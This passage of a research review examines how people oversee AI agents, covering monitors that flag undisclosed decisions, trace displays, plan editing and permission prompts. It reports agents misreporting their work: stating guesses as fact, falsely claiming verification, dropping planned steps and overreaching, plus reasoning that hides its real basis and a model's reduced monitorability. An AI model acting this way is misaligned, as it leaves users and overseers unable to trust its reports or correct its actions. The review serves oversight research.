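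Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training rewards agents for appearing to finish their tasks, because a grader who sees only an agent's summary may rate a convincing one above an honest account of partial work.

### Whether visible reasoning shows the reason

A common way to test visible reasoning is to add a hint to a question and see whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In one case, a model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Its written steps looked like a calculation, but an analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from 4 and chosen an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it. Models can also make a mistake in their written reasoning and correct it internally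 without writing down the correction. These tests used single questions and models from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current agents on long tasks.

Other evidence suggests that the reasoning matters more when the model needs it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings from 2025 that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model could not do the task without it, but also a 2026 finding that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether errors inserted into the reasoning change what follows, and argues that the difficulty of the task affects the result. Models trained to reason at length are substantially more faithful than others, according to work summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026), though that work tested only one kind of hint. A user cannot tell whether the model needed its reasoning,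 and may not see all of it. Only 11.5% of the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning, and its typical length was 40 characters, which suggests a summary. OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's reasoning can be monitored, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI notes, however, that its evidence of the model evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so.

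### Linking decisions to evidence

Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to check each claim in a report against the record, guided by their list of common problems. It found 87% of the claims the researchers had marked as unfaithful, and 91% of its flags were correct. The same model found only 60% when they simply asked it to look for unfaithful claims.

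But every claim in a report can be true and the report can still leave out the decision the user would have objected to. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested whether a second model, which they call a monitor, can pick out such decisions. Their benchmark has three sets of 100 software examples:

- *SpecGAP* represents choices that the instructions left open. The researchers took finished software with a complete specification and deleted requirements from the specification, 484 in total. The monitor has to find what the software does that the shortened text no longer settles. For example, a missing rule about unanswered test questions could reverse a ranking.
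- *SilentSwap* represents silent departures from the specification. The text stays complete, but the researchers changed five behaviours in each program without causing any existing test to fail. A program might accept answers with a similar meaning where the specification requires an exact match.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real SWE-chat sessions in which the user later objected to something. The monitor sees the session up to that point and has to name the decision that the user should have been asked to confirm. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data that the user wanted to keep.

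SpecGAP and SilentSwap have clear answers because researchers created the problems, but no agent made the choices in them while working for a user. FeedbackTrace contains real decisions, but only ones that a user noticed and complained about.

Sun and colleagues help the monitor by reorganising the material before it starts reading. For a session log, an ordinary program splits the log into pieces, each either a paragraph of the agent's text or a tool call with its result, and gives each piece an identifier and its original position. The program then groups each user request with the actions and replies that belong to it, sorts these groups by task and links tasks that refer to each other. For software, it groups the condition, operation and result of each behaviour. The monitor reads the reorganised version, describes the decision that needs checking and cites the identifiers of one or two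 pieces as evidence.

In the traveller's case, the record would show her request to keep a window seat alongside the call that booked the 20:15 without choosing a seat and the reply that everything was arranged. The monitor could warn her that she might have lost the seat. This warning would also be testimony, but it would point her to the entry in the record that could confirm it.

The table shows the best score among the eight tested models, with and without the reorganised evidence. Scores run from 0 to 1. The scoring rules differ between sets, so only the two versions of the same score are comparable.

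| Test set | Describing the decision: original material | Describing the decision: linked evidence | Finding the evidence: original material | Finding the evidence: linked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | 0.494 | 0.558 | 0.501 | 0.603 |
| SilentSwap | 0.690 | 0.730 | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace | 0.513 | 0.518 | 0.550 | 0.610 |

The method helped most with finding the changed code in SilentSwap. On real user feedback, the best score for describing the decision hardly changed. Some models improved there, including Claude Sonnet 5, which rose from 0.378 to 0.480. GPT-5.6 Terra, which had the best score with the original log, fell from 0.513 to 0.508. Two language models judged the descriptions, and one consistently gave lower marks on the user feedback set, so small differences mean little.

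Linked evidence seems more useful in long sessions, which users are also least likely to read. When the monitor read the original log, it cited a correct piece of evidence in 67% of FeedbackTrace examples from the shortest third of sessions but only 42% from the longest third, averaged over three models. Using the reorganised version raised the figure for the longest third by 11 percentage points.

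However, when Sun and colleagues examined three models' failures on FeedbackTrace, they found that the monitor had seen the relevant events every time but had failed to recognise which decision mattered or to describe it fully. This may be hard to fix by rearranging the log, because what matters depends on the user. For example, losing a window seat would upset some travellers but not others.

A monitor can also waste the user's attention with unnecessary warnings. A separate test mixed 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that needed a warning with 50 that did not. The table shows how often three monitors gave a warning when they had the linked evidence.

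| Monitor | Warned when it should have | Warned when it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna gave a warning in nearly every session, so it caught nearly all of those that needed one, but a user would soon learn to ignore its warnings. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the sessions that needed a warning. Without the linked evidence, it gave false warnings in 36% of the other sessions, so reducing false warnings may be the method's most practical benefit.

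Sun and colleagues also added the method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran five research tasks once with it and once without. In one task, the agent without the method reported that a check of an online service had passed. With the method, the agent found that the check had reused a stored response, and it reported that it had not tested the live connection. In another task, the agent with the method asked the user whether accuracy or recall mattered more before choosing a setting, while the agent without it chose first and explained afterwards. The researchers built each task around a known problem and ran each version only once, so these cases are demonstrations. They ran no user study, so they did not test whether people can find errors from such evidence.

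The traveller would also need evidence that makes sense to someone who cannot program. For agents that operate websites, *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) attaches a check to each important step, describing how the page should look before or after it. In one example, a user asked for a one-way flight and the agent selected "round trip" from the menu. A check that the page should show "one-way" would let the traveller compare the requirement with the page, without relying on the agent's report or replaying its steps.

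## Whether users find an agent's errors from its record

A user can miss an agent's mistake even when the record contains clear evidence of it. To find the mistake, she has to notice that some detail matters, locate the evidence about it, and compare that evidence with what she asked for. A display that helps with one of these steps may not help with the others.

### How a guess disappears

Suppose a traveller asks an agent for the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon that includes a checked bag. An invented record of its work might look like this:

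| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searched for Friday flights | Three flights, at €64, €71 and €92 |
| 2 | Opened the conditions for the €64 fare | Cabin bag only |
| 3 | Opened the conditions for the €71 fare | The page did not load |
| 4 | Wrote that fares of this type normally include a checked bag | Nothing, because it looked nothing up |
| 5 | Opened the conditions for the €92 fare | Checked bag included |

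The agent then reports that it compared all three flights and that the cheapest one with a checked bag costs €71. The report reads well, but it states the guess in step 4 as fact and does not mention that a page failed to load.

To catch this, the traveller has to notice that the answer depends on the bag, find step 3, and realise that a missing page is not evidence either way. Even then she would have to check with the airline to know whether the answer is wrong, since the €71 fare might include a bag. Finding such an error is manageable with five steps, but much harder with the dozens of actions in a typical coding session.

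*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs in which agents failed and found that in 72% of them, something earlier in the record contradicted the error. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on the contradiction. People who check the record may also miss where the error began, because the step they pick as decisive often comes after the one that introduced the wrong belief. The traveller, for example, might blame the final report when the error began with the guess.

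A correct answer can also hide errors in the record. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that found the right essay title but falsely claimed to have independently verified every condition in the question. Many of the language-model set-ups that the paper tested for finding errors reported none in this case, apparently because the answer was correct. A person who checks only the answer would also miss the false claim, and might trust the agent's next claim of verification too much.

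### What people missed while using an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses websites, runs code and handles files. Its display lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and keeps screenshots of the browser. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology firm and had some experience of agents.

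In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could change the plan or take over the browser. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to collect every tuna appetizer from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

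The aquarium errors resemble the guess about the bag. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Only two participants realised that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

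In the pizza task, one participant also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. In the recipe task, the agent's usual error was not scrolling down to the appetizer section. Omissions like this are especially hard to find in a list of actions.

Some participants noticed a problem but accepted it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another accepted five recipes out of six as good enough. That may have been sensible, since the person who wants the recipes can decide how many she needs. But it means that a researcher and a user may list different errors.

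Participants complained that the display was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried three ways of shortening it.

### Three shorter displays

All three displays linked to screenshots with the important parts highlighted, and the full trace stayed available beside them.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows.
- The *citation* display was a short written account of the answer and how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the matching screenshot.
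- The *specification* had a checklist of what a correct answer required and a list of assumptions the agent had made, such as that a museum member would not bring guests.

For the Lisbon flight, the flowchart would show three fares going into a comparison. The specification would have a line for the checked bag, which is where the traveller needs to look.

Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. With each display, participants judged three finished tasks, two of which had wrong answers. They could say that the result was correct, that it was incorrect, or that they had too little information to tell. For some tasks, this last response counted as right.

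| Display | Judged wrong answers correctly | Judged correct answers correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People using the specification did best but took longest, and they went back to the full trace more often. The first column represents only 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own tasks, so the errors shown with the flowchart may simply have been harder to find.

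People's written reasons for their verdicts are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process. But an agent can execute a step of a sensible plan badly, as it did in the Lisbon search, and a flowchart mainly shows the plan. Others accepted a wrong answer because they saw evidence for it on the screen, but they had not opened all the screenshots.

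Hiding the process also caused problems. Some participants found the specification disconnected from what the agent had done, and one called its context "very torn apart". Participants ranked the original long display as their least preferred, but those who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. They seemed to want the detail available without having to read it all.

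### Faster and more confident, but no more errors found

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption scrolled to the relevant text and screenshot. The researchers compared this display with a copy of the original one.

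Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with each display. Half of the answers were wrong, and all of them came from real runs of Magentic-UI with GPT-5. Participants had about five minutes per task and could use the web freely. They said whether the answer was correct and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages and averages.

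| | Original display | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% (35 of 48) | 77.1% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers spotted | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when spotting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, all verdicts | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Confidence when spotting a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
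| Confidence when accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The redesigned display did not help people spot more errors. They found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that people rejected with the original display. They spotted errors about 40 seconds faster with the redesign, which is a benefit if the result holds up.

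The change in confidence may matter more. With the original display, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was correct (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so they could have used their doubts to decide which answers to check again. With the redesign, they were about equally confident whether the answer was correct (4.71) or wrong (4.82), so they could no longer use their doubts this way.

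These results come from 12 people. The 95% confidence intervals for the differences in accuracy, speed and overall confidence all include zero. The interval for confidence when accepting a wrong answer barely excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88, in units of the ratings' typical spread), and its calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups, although the same people gave them. The study gives good reason to measure confidence in future tests of such displays, but it does not reliably show how much a display raises it.

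### Why the redesign may have reassured people

The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared the requirements and highlights by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a tick, which looked like the result of an inspection. In the Lisbon example, the line for the checked bag could have a green tick because of the guess in step 4, whereas an independent check might have produced a question mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the ticks raised confidence, but they did not test a version without them.

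Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Most verified calculations, and some compared the text with the screenshots, but they missed errors elsewhere. One participant went through the plan, the requirements and the assumptions, found that each made sense, and concluded that the answer was correct. Another pointed out that users could check individual facts but not whether the agent had searched thoroughly.

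Access to the web may have hidden some of the redesign's benefit. Many participants checked the answer by doing the task themselves, and people who do that rely less on either display. Few people would do this at home for a low-stakes task, since they use the agent to save time. Several participants doubted that they would check answers so carefully in everyday life.

The setting was artificial in other ways. Participants had to imagine that they had requested the tasks. They also knew that their job was to judge the answers, which probably made them more alert than ordinary users. But someone really planning a trip to the aquarium would know where she lived, and might notice a wrong assumption about residency that a participant had no reason to question. Each task also had a single correct answer, whereas people in the first study often changed their minds about what they wanted once they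 saw the results.

### A study with better results

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested VibeTrace, a display that draws a coding agent's run as a graph. Each node is an action, such as reading a file or running a command. Larger nodes show actions that took longer, and red nodes show failures. They compared VibeTrace with the ordinary text log of OpenCode, the coding agent it is built on.

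The 20 participants had all used coding agents. They saw ten excerpts from real coding sessions, five in each format, and answered one multiple-choice question about each. The questions were about what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused it. Participants answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graph and 76% with the log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with the graph and 100 seconds with the log. Both differences were statistically significant.

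Differences between the users probably don't explain why this study had better results than the one with Magentic-UI. Both groups were used to working with agents, although the coding agent's users may have been more familiar with the kind of trace they saw.

The tasks differed much more. A reader who is asked about the cause of an error already knows there is one, and with answer options she only has to recognise the right one. She mostly has to locate the evidence, and a graph with failures marked in red is well suited to that. The Magentic-UI participants had to decide whether anything was wrong. Even so, those who found an error seemed to find it faster with the redesigned display, so both studies suggest that a better layout helps people locate evidence.

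The errors may also have differed. A failed command leaves an error message that VibeTrace can colour red, while an estimated youth price produces no error message. In the Lisbon example, the page that did not load would stand out, but the guess after it would look like any other step. VibeTrace also had an easier comparison because it was compared with a plain text log, while the original Magentic-UI display already had summaries and linked screenshots.

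Yan and colleagues did not measure confidence, so they could not have detected the problem that appeared with Magentic-UI. A closer comparison would give people complete runs, some without errors, and ask them whether each result is right and how sure they are.

One of their case studies shows how quickly a reader can return to the agent's own account. A user saw three red nodes in a long run and opened each one. He worked out that the first, a temporary limit on web searches, had done no harm. To understand the rest, he opened the final node and read the agent's summary, in which the agent reported that it had lacked a tool for writing files. That explanation may well have been right, but the 12 experienced users Yan and colleagues interviewed before building VibeTrace had questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and preferred to see observable actions.

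### Raw, summarised and verified reasoning

Researchers have also tested how people read the written reasoning of language models that answer single questions. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, showed people five questions about the timing of events, together with an answer and one of four versions of the reasoning. The raw version came from the model DeepSeek R1. Another language model wrote a summary of it and a separate explanation of the answer. For the verified version, an algorithm picked out the facts that settled the question. Each version had its own 25 raters. (The paper gives the total as both 100 and 125.)

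| Version | "I understood the reasoning" (out of 5) | Consistent with the facts (out of 5) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.46 | 3.34 | 4.65 |
| Summary | 4.55 | 4.24 | 2.87 |
| Explanation written afterwards | 4.27 | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Verified | 4.56 | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Raters found the raw reasoning hardest to follow and most tiring. The differences between the raw and verified versions were statistically significant on every measure.

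Raters scored the summary almost a point higher than the raw version for consistency with the facts, although it condensed the same reasoning. The higher score may be partly deserved if the summary leaves out false starts. But raters may also have taken clear writing as a sign of sound reasoning, which is how readers can miss a guess in a fluent report. Bhambri and colleagues did not ask anyone to find an error, so the ratings do not show which version would best help people find one.

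*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, measured what people did with a model's reasoning. Its 559 participants solved ten problems similar to those in the American law school admission test. One group saw only the model's answer, another saw the full reasoning before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer. In a poster about the study, Fernandes explains that the full reasoning came first to make people think for themselves before they saw the answer.

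People with summaries performed about as well as those with only the answer, but they trusted the system more and found it more pleasant to use. This resembles the effect found with Magentic-UI, but the sample was much larger. Showing the full reasoning did not help either. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) cite the study in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* as evidence that long reasoning can make people perform worse and leave them unable to judge how well they are doing.

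These logic problems had one answer each and involved no tools or websites, and the only thing to read was the model's reasoning. Somebody solving one has to follow the argument, whereas a traveller can check a claim about baggage against a page that the agent opened.

### How people check agents at work

People who use agents daily seem to have the same difficulty with traces. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 daily users at a large technology company. Ten said they often watched an agent while it worked, to catch errors or wrong assumptions. One had stopped a run after seeing that the agent was looking in the wrong folder. But participants mostly described the traces as illegible, and watching them often felt like a waste of time.

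The researchers then built Sidecar, a chat panel next to the agent that reads the run and points out decisions the agent has made by itself. In a test with 16 people, it helped participants notice choices they had never specified in their instructions. It also reduced the share of waiting time they spent on unrelated things from 35% to 13%. But they reported a higher mental workload, partly because they had to work out how each suggestion related to the agent's task.

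For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they oversee coding agents. Much of this work took place before the agent started, when developers set limits on what it could do, agreed on a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because small tasks finish quickly, and did most of their checking afterwards.

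How carefully the developers checked the agent's code depended on what they were building. One read and approved every line of serious software, because colleagues would rely on him to know what it did. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The agent's code was harder to review than code they had written themselves. After asking the agent to fix one problem, they felt they had to review everything again in case it had changed something else.

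The developers took shortcuts to cope. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. This is risky because agents often drop planned steps, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. Some skimmed the output, the agent's reasons or its list of changes for anything odd. Skimming can catch a missing file but not a guessed price, because it looks like any other price.

Others relied on tests. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their own work almost every time, but repaired only about half of the errors they correctly found. When a check reported an error, it was right about 93% of the time, but many wrong solutions passed. A failure on the agent's own checks is therefore much stronger evidence than a pass. Several developers said that reviewing test results could replace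 reading the code only if the tests were good.

Developers tended to trust the agent when they lacked the expertise to judge its work. One released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but he admitted that he was no judge of the language. Another developer gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Comparing agents can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, but they will also agree if both misread the request in the same way.

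Dhanorkar and colleagues see these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. The interviews show what developers said they did, but not how many errors they missed as a result. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at the same company as the researchers. The researchers also caution that participants gave their agents fairly small tasks. Longer tasks would presumably make skimming less reliable.

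Like the traveller, most of these developers cannot alter the model inside the agent. One did not know who had chosen the model and assumed another team had. But the developers can read code, run tests and recognise a suspicious file name. This expertise would not help the traveller's neighbour, who has never programmed. One person Pu and colleagues interviewed, who had no technical background and could not evaluate what the agent was doing, said, "I basically trust it."

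## Correcting an agent without changing it

Users can change an outcome without changing the agent. The owner of a robot that has stopped in the kitchen cannot retrain it, but she may be able to get it moving again. A traveller can remove a step from an agent's plan, refuse a payment or complain afterwards. The earlier table that paired such actions with information was based on interviews and inference. The experiments below test more directly what users need to know, because participants could make a correction or at least choose one.

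### Helping a robot that has stopped

*Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studied a simulated robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, each with its own remedy. The object could be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects, or the robot could be lost or have a motor control fault. The researchers wrote four kinds of explanation and compared them with no explanation.

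| Explanation | What participants read if the object was hidden |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
| Failed action and cause | The same, because the object is hidden from view |
| Previous and failed actions | The robot finished scanning from where it stood but could not find the object |
| Previous action, failed action and cause | The same, because the object is hidden from view |

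"The robot could not find the object" is true whether the milk is behind a cereal box or still in the fridge, and the owner would do something different in each case. Naming the failed action reduces the six possible causes to two, but she has to know which one it was to choose a remedy.

The 70 participants, recruited online, first watched three successful runs. They then diagnosed six failures without help and another twelve with the explanations given to their group, identifying the cause and the remedy each time. Das and colleagues measured how much each person's accuracy score rose between the two rounds. They excluded ten other people who made no mistakes in the unaided round, since those people were probably not novices.

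People identified the fault better when they were told the cause than when they were given no explanation (p = 0.0012) or told only which action failed. The results for remedies were less clear, since people who read the cause improved more than those without explanations (p = 0.007), but the overall effect of including it was not significant. Mentioning the previous action also seemed to help, but half of the people who read about it also read the cause, so the comparison with no explanation does not isolate its effect.

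The result may have been weaker partly because the explanations named the problem but left people to work out the solution. Das and colleagues cite work by Knepper and colleagues in which robots got help more successfully when they told people what to do, though a robot can only do that if it can identify the remedy.

Explanations were most clearly useful for faults people could not see, such as when the robot was lost but nothing in the kitchen looked wrong. Here the fullest explanation significantly improved people's choice of remedy compared with no explanation (p = 0.044). For visible faults, such as a hidden object, no type of explanation gave people a significant advantage in choosing the remedy, perhaps because they could often see what to do.

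An earlier experiment by the same researchers, *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), gives somewhat stronger evidence about remedies. Its 45 participants chose the right remedy significantly more often when they knew the cause of the failure than when they had no explanation or knew only which action had failed.

In both studies the researchers had caused the failures themselves, so they could write correct explanations. A real robot has to diagnose its own failures. For the 2021 study, Das and colleagues trained a neural network on failures in the kitchen to write explanations from data about the robot and its surroundings. In a simulated office, the network produced exactly the right wording about 82% of the time. It often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others, which would lead the owner to move the wrong thing.

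In a second test, with 41 people, the network's explanations worked about as well as the handwritten ones. Both helped people find the fault. For choosing a remedy, the handwritten explanations were significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.038), while the generated ones narrowly missed significance (p = 0.060). The researchers had trained ten versions of the network and used the one that did best on the same office simulations, so it might do worse in an unfamiliar home. Participants also only chose remedies on a screen, and someone who chooses the right one might still fail to free a robot's arm.

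### Learning to steer by trial and error

People can sometimes correct an agent without being told anything about it. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of non-experts had half an hour with a cart that balanced a pole. The agent driving the cart had learned to keep the pole upright, but not to stay on the screen. The players had to get the cart to the right of blue gates and to the left of red ones, and the agent had no information about the gates.

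Their only controls were two circles, which they could move and resize. At each step, apart from occasional random moves, the software chose the cart's action by combining two sets of preferences:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; m(a)\, i(a)$$

Here $m(a)$ is how strongly the trained agent favours action $a$, and $i(a)$ is how strongly the circles favour it. Suppose the agent scores left at 0.6 and right at 0.4, while the circles score left at 0.3 and right at 0.7. The products are 0.18 for left and 0.28 for right, so the cart goes right, although the agent prefers left. The trained model is unchanged, and the cart returns to its old behaviour if the circles are removed.

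One player in each pair controlled the circles, and the other saw the gates and the score on a separate screen. They talked over a video call, which let the researchers hear how the players made sense of the game. Nobody told the players the rules or what the circles did. The table covers the 21 pairs with complete game logs.

| Performance | Pairs | Average gates passed in a row | Share of gates passed | Average playing time |
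|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.34 to 0.84 | 26% to 47% | about 13 minutes |
| Intermediate | 6 | 1.19 to 2.36 | 54% to 70% | about 12 minutes |
| High | 8 | 3.69 to 11.29 | 79% to 92% | about 21 minutes |

Boulard and colleagues count the 14 intermediate- and high-performing pairs as having learned to configure the agent. This is generous to the intermediate pairs, since even the easiest level had four gates. The high-performing pairs spent more of their half hour playing rather than paused. They may have improved because they practised more, or paused less because they were doing well.

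The study also doesn't show how far the cart would have got by itself. One pair passed 12 gates in their first attempt without touching the circles, which started at a medium size that helped keep the cart on the screen. Once they began to experiment, they never passed more than one gate in a row until their last attempt. Some of the other pairs' success may also have come from the agent and the starting position.

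Pairs who overrode the agent more often did not consistently get better results. The best pair's circles overrode it in only 4.8% of steps. This pair had placed the circles so that the agent could keep balancing the pole while its natural swing carried it towards the gates. The pair who overrode the agent most, in 17.9% of steps, were among the weakest, although another pair did well with 15.2%.

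Of the 22 players who controlled the circles, 20 felt that they had an effect, but their theories about it were often wrong. The circles pull the cart, but several players compared them to magnets that push it away. A sudden pull tips the pole the other way, so the agent drives the cart back under the pole, and the cart ends up moving away from the circle. The belief that big circles push the cart is therefore wrong about the mechanism but still a good guide to using the circles. Boulard and colleagues suspect that the correct explanation would have confused people.

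That may well be right for this game, but the false account works only because the agent keeps correcting the pole in the same way. A player who relied on the account with a different agent could not tell why it had stopped working.

The study had no group that received an explanation, so it cannot show that working control can replace one. Boulard and colleagues do not claim that it can, and they recommend using both. Seven pairs never averaged more than one gate. Several of them kept failing in the same way, which gave them little idea of what to change. A sentence such as "a larger circle on the left usually sends the cart to the right" might have saved them most of the half hour.

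The game also made it unusually easy to experiment. Players saw the effect of each change immediately, and mistakes had no penalty. One of the weakest pairs failed 39 times. Boulard and colleagues recommend that designers provide immediate feedback, visible limits and time to experiment. An owner could learn to steer a vacuum cleaner this way, but a traveller cannot keep booking the wrong flights to learn how an agent interprets her requests.

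### Editing the plan

When mistakes could have serious consequences, users need to make corrections before the agent acts, and a written plan lets them do this. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) tested this approach with 248 people and six everyday tasks, including booking a flight and paying by credit card. A language-model agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The study examined how users' involvement at each stage affected their trust and the results.

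The agents worked well when the plan was good and users helped carry it out where necessary. But people too easily trusted plans that merely seemed plausible. This is a serious problem for plan editing, because a user has no reason to edit a plan that looks right. A user who does make changes also needs to know enough about the task to avoid spoiling a sound plan.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a particular command. The traveller can notice that her agent's plan omits her window seat and add a step, but she cannot tell from the plan that the agent will search for the wrong Friday, because the date appears only when the agent calls the airline's system.

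A plan would be more useful for correcting an agent if it listed the values and assumptions that matter, such as the date, the highest acceptable price and whether the seat can change. Even then, the agent may not follow the correction. Agents often drop steps they have planned, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found with coding agents, so the traveller would still have to check that the agent hadn't dropped the step about the seat.

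### Stepping in while the agent works

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared planning with closer supervision. Computer-use agents operate websites and other software much as a person would. The 48 participants used these agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how the user and agent divided the work and how closely the user stayed involved.

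Agents took fewer problematic actions under the strategies based on plans, but participants using those strategies were not correspondingly better at intervening when one did occur. Planning therefore seems to work mainly by preventing problems, and a user who has agreed to a plan still needs help recognising the problems that remain.

Participants' accounts suggest that they needed both a way to intervene and the awareness, during the run, that a particular moment called for their judgement. Suppose an airline's page has preselected travel insurance and the agent is about to continue. The traveller may be watching and have a pause button, yet see only another page of a booking form. A notice that the next click adds €24 for something she did not request would show her why this page is different.

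More detail about every step would probably not have the same effect. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a redesigned display made people faster and more confident but didn't help them find more errors. They also cite earlier studies in which agents that let users step in performed better than fully autonomous ones. Letting users step in can therefore help, if they notice when to do it.

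In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, no strategy was best on every rating, and trust differed most clearly between situations. This makes it hard to recommend one level of involvement for all tasks. A user may reasonably let an agent compare hotels unattended but want to approve the booking herself.

### Deciding what to allow

Many agents pause to ask permission before actions such as running a command, changing a file or opening an outside service. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to these requests, then surveyed 115 more.

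The practitioners understood agents mainly through what they could observe, such as outputs, file changes and logs. They were less sure what data the agents used and what else happened out of sight. When deciding whether to grant a request, they considered how much the action could affect, how risky it was, whether it suited the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access, and stricter about sensitive data, privileged access, destructive commands and anything outside the task.

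A useful request would therefore explain the consequences of an action and how it relates to the task. With many requests, the user has to work these out from the command. The software professionals in this study had the background to attempt that, and 14 of the 18 interviewees used agents daily. The traveller, however, might see a string of code and an "Allow" button.

Salerno and colleagues recommend several changes to permission systems, and three of them concern what the user's answer means:

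- *Permission is not the same as intention.* The traveller may let the agent use her card for a change fee. This makes it technically possible for the agent to buy a seat upgrade, which she never wanted.
- *Rejecting one action is not the same as rejecting the whole approach.* If she refuses a €92 fare, the agent needs to know whether she wants a cheaper flight or no longer wants to travel that day.
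- *Repeated approval may not be a preference.* Somebody who has clicked "Allow" twenty times may simply be tired of the question, so the agent should not take this as consent to the twenty-first action.

They also want systems to make consequential actions easier to review and to show more clearly whether the user can undo an action.

Users might avoid fatigue by writing rules in advance, but these rules may work less well than expected. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some had an AI model review the actions, and others wrote their own rules. The users' rules blocked less overreach (actions beyond what the agent should have done) than either other method.

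Asking for approval each time was no guarantee either, because people had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions. The user has to foresee what an agent might do when she sets a rule, and recognise a problem when the agent asks for approval. Both require her to know what the action will lead to, which a prompt does not by itself tell her.

The timing of the prompt may also matter. Salerno and colleagues cite another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during the task rather than only at the end. This preference does not show that they caught more mistakes, but a correction halfway through leaves less work to redo than one at the end.

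### Contesting a decision

Someone who had no chance to approve an action may still be able to challenge it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment.

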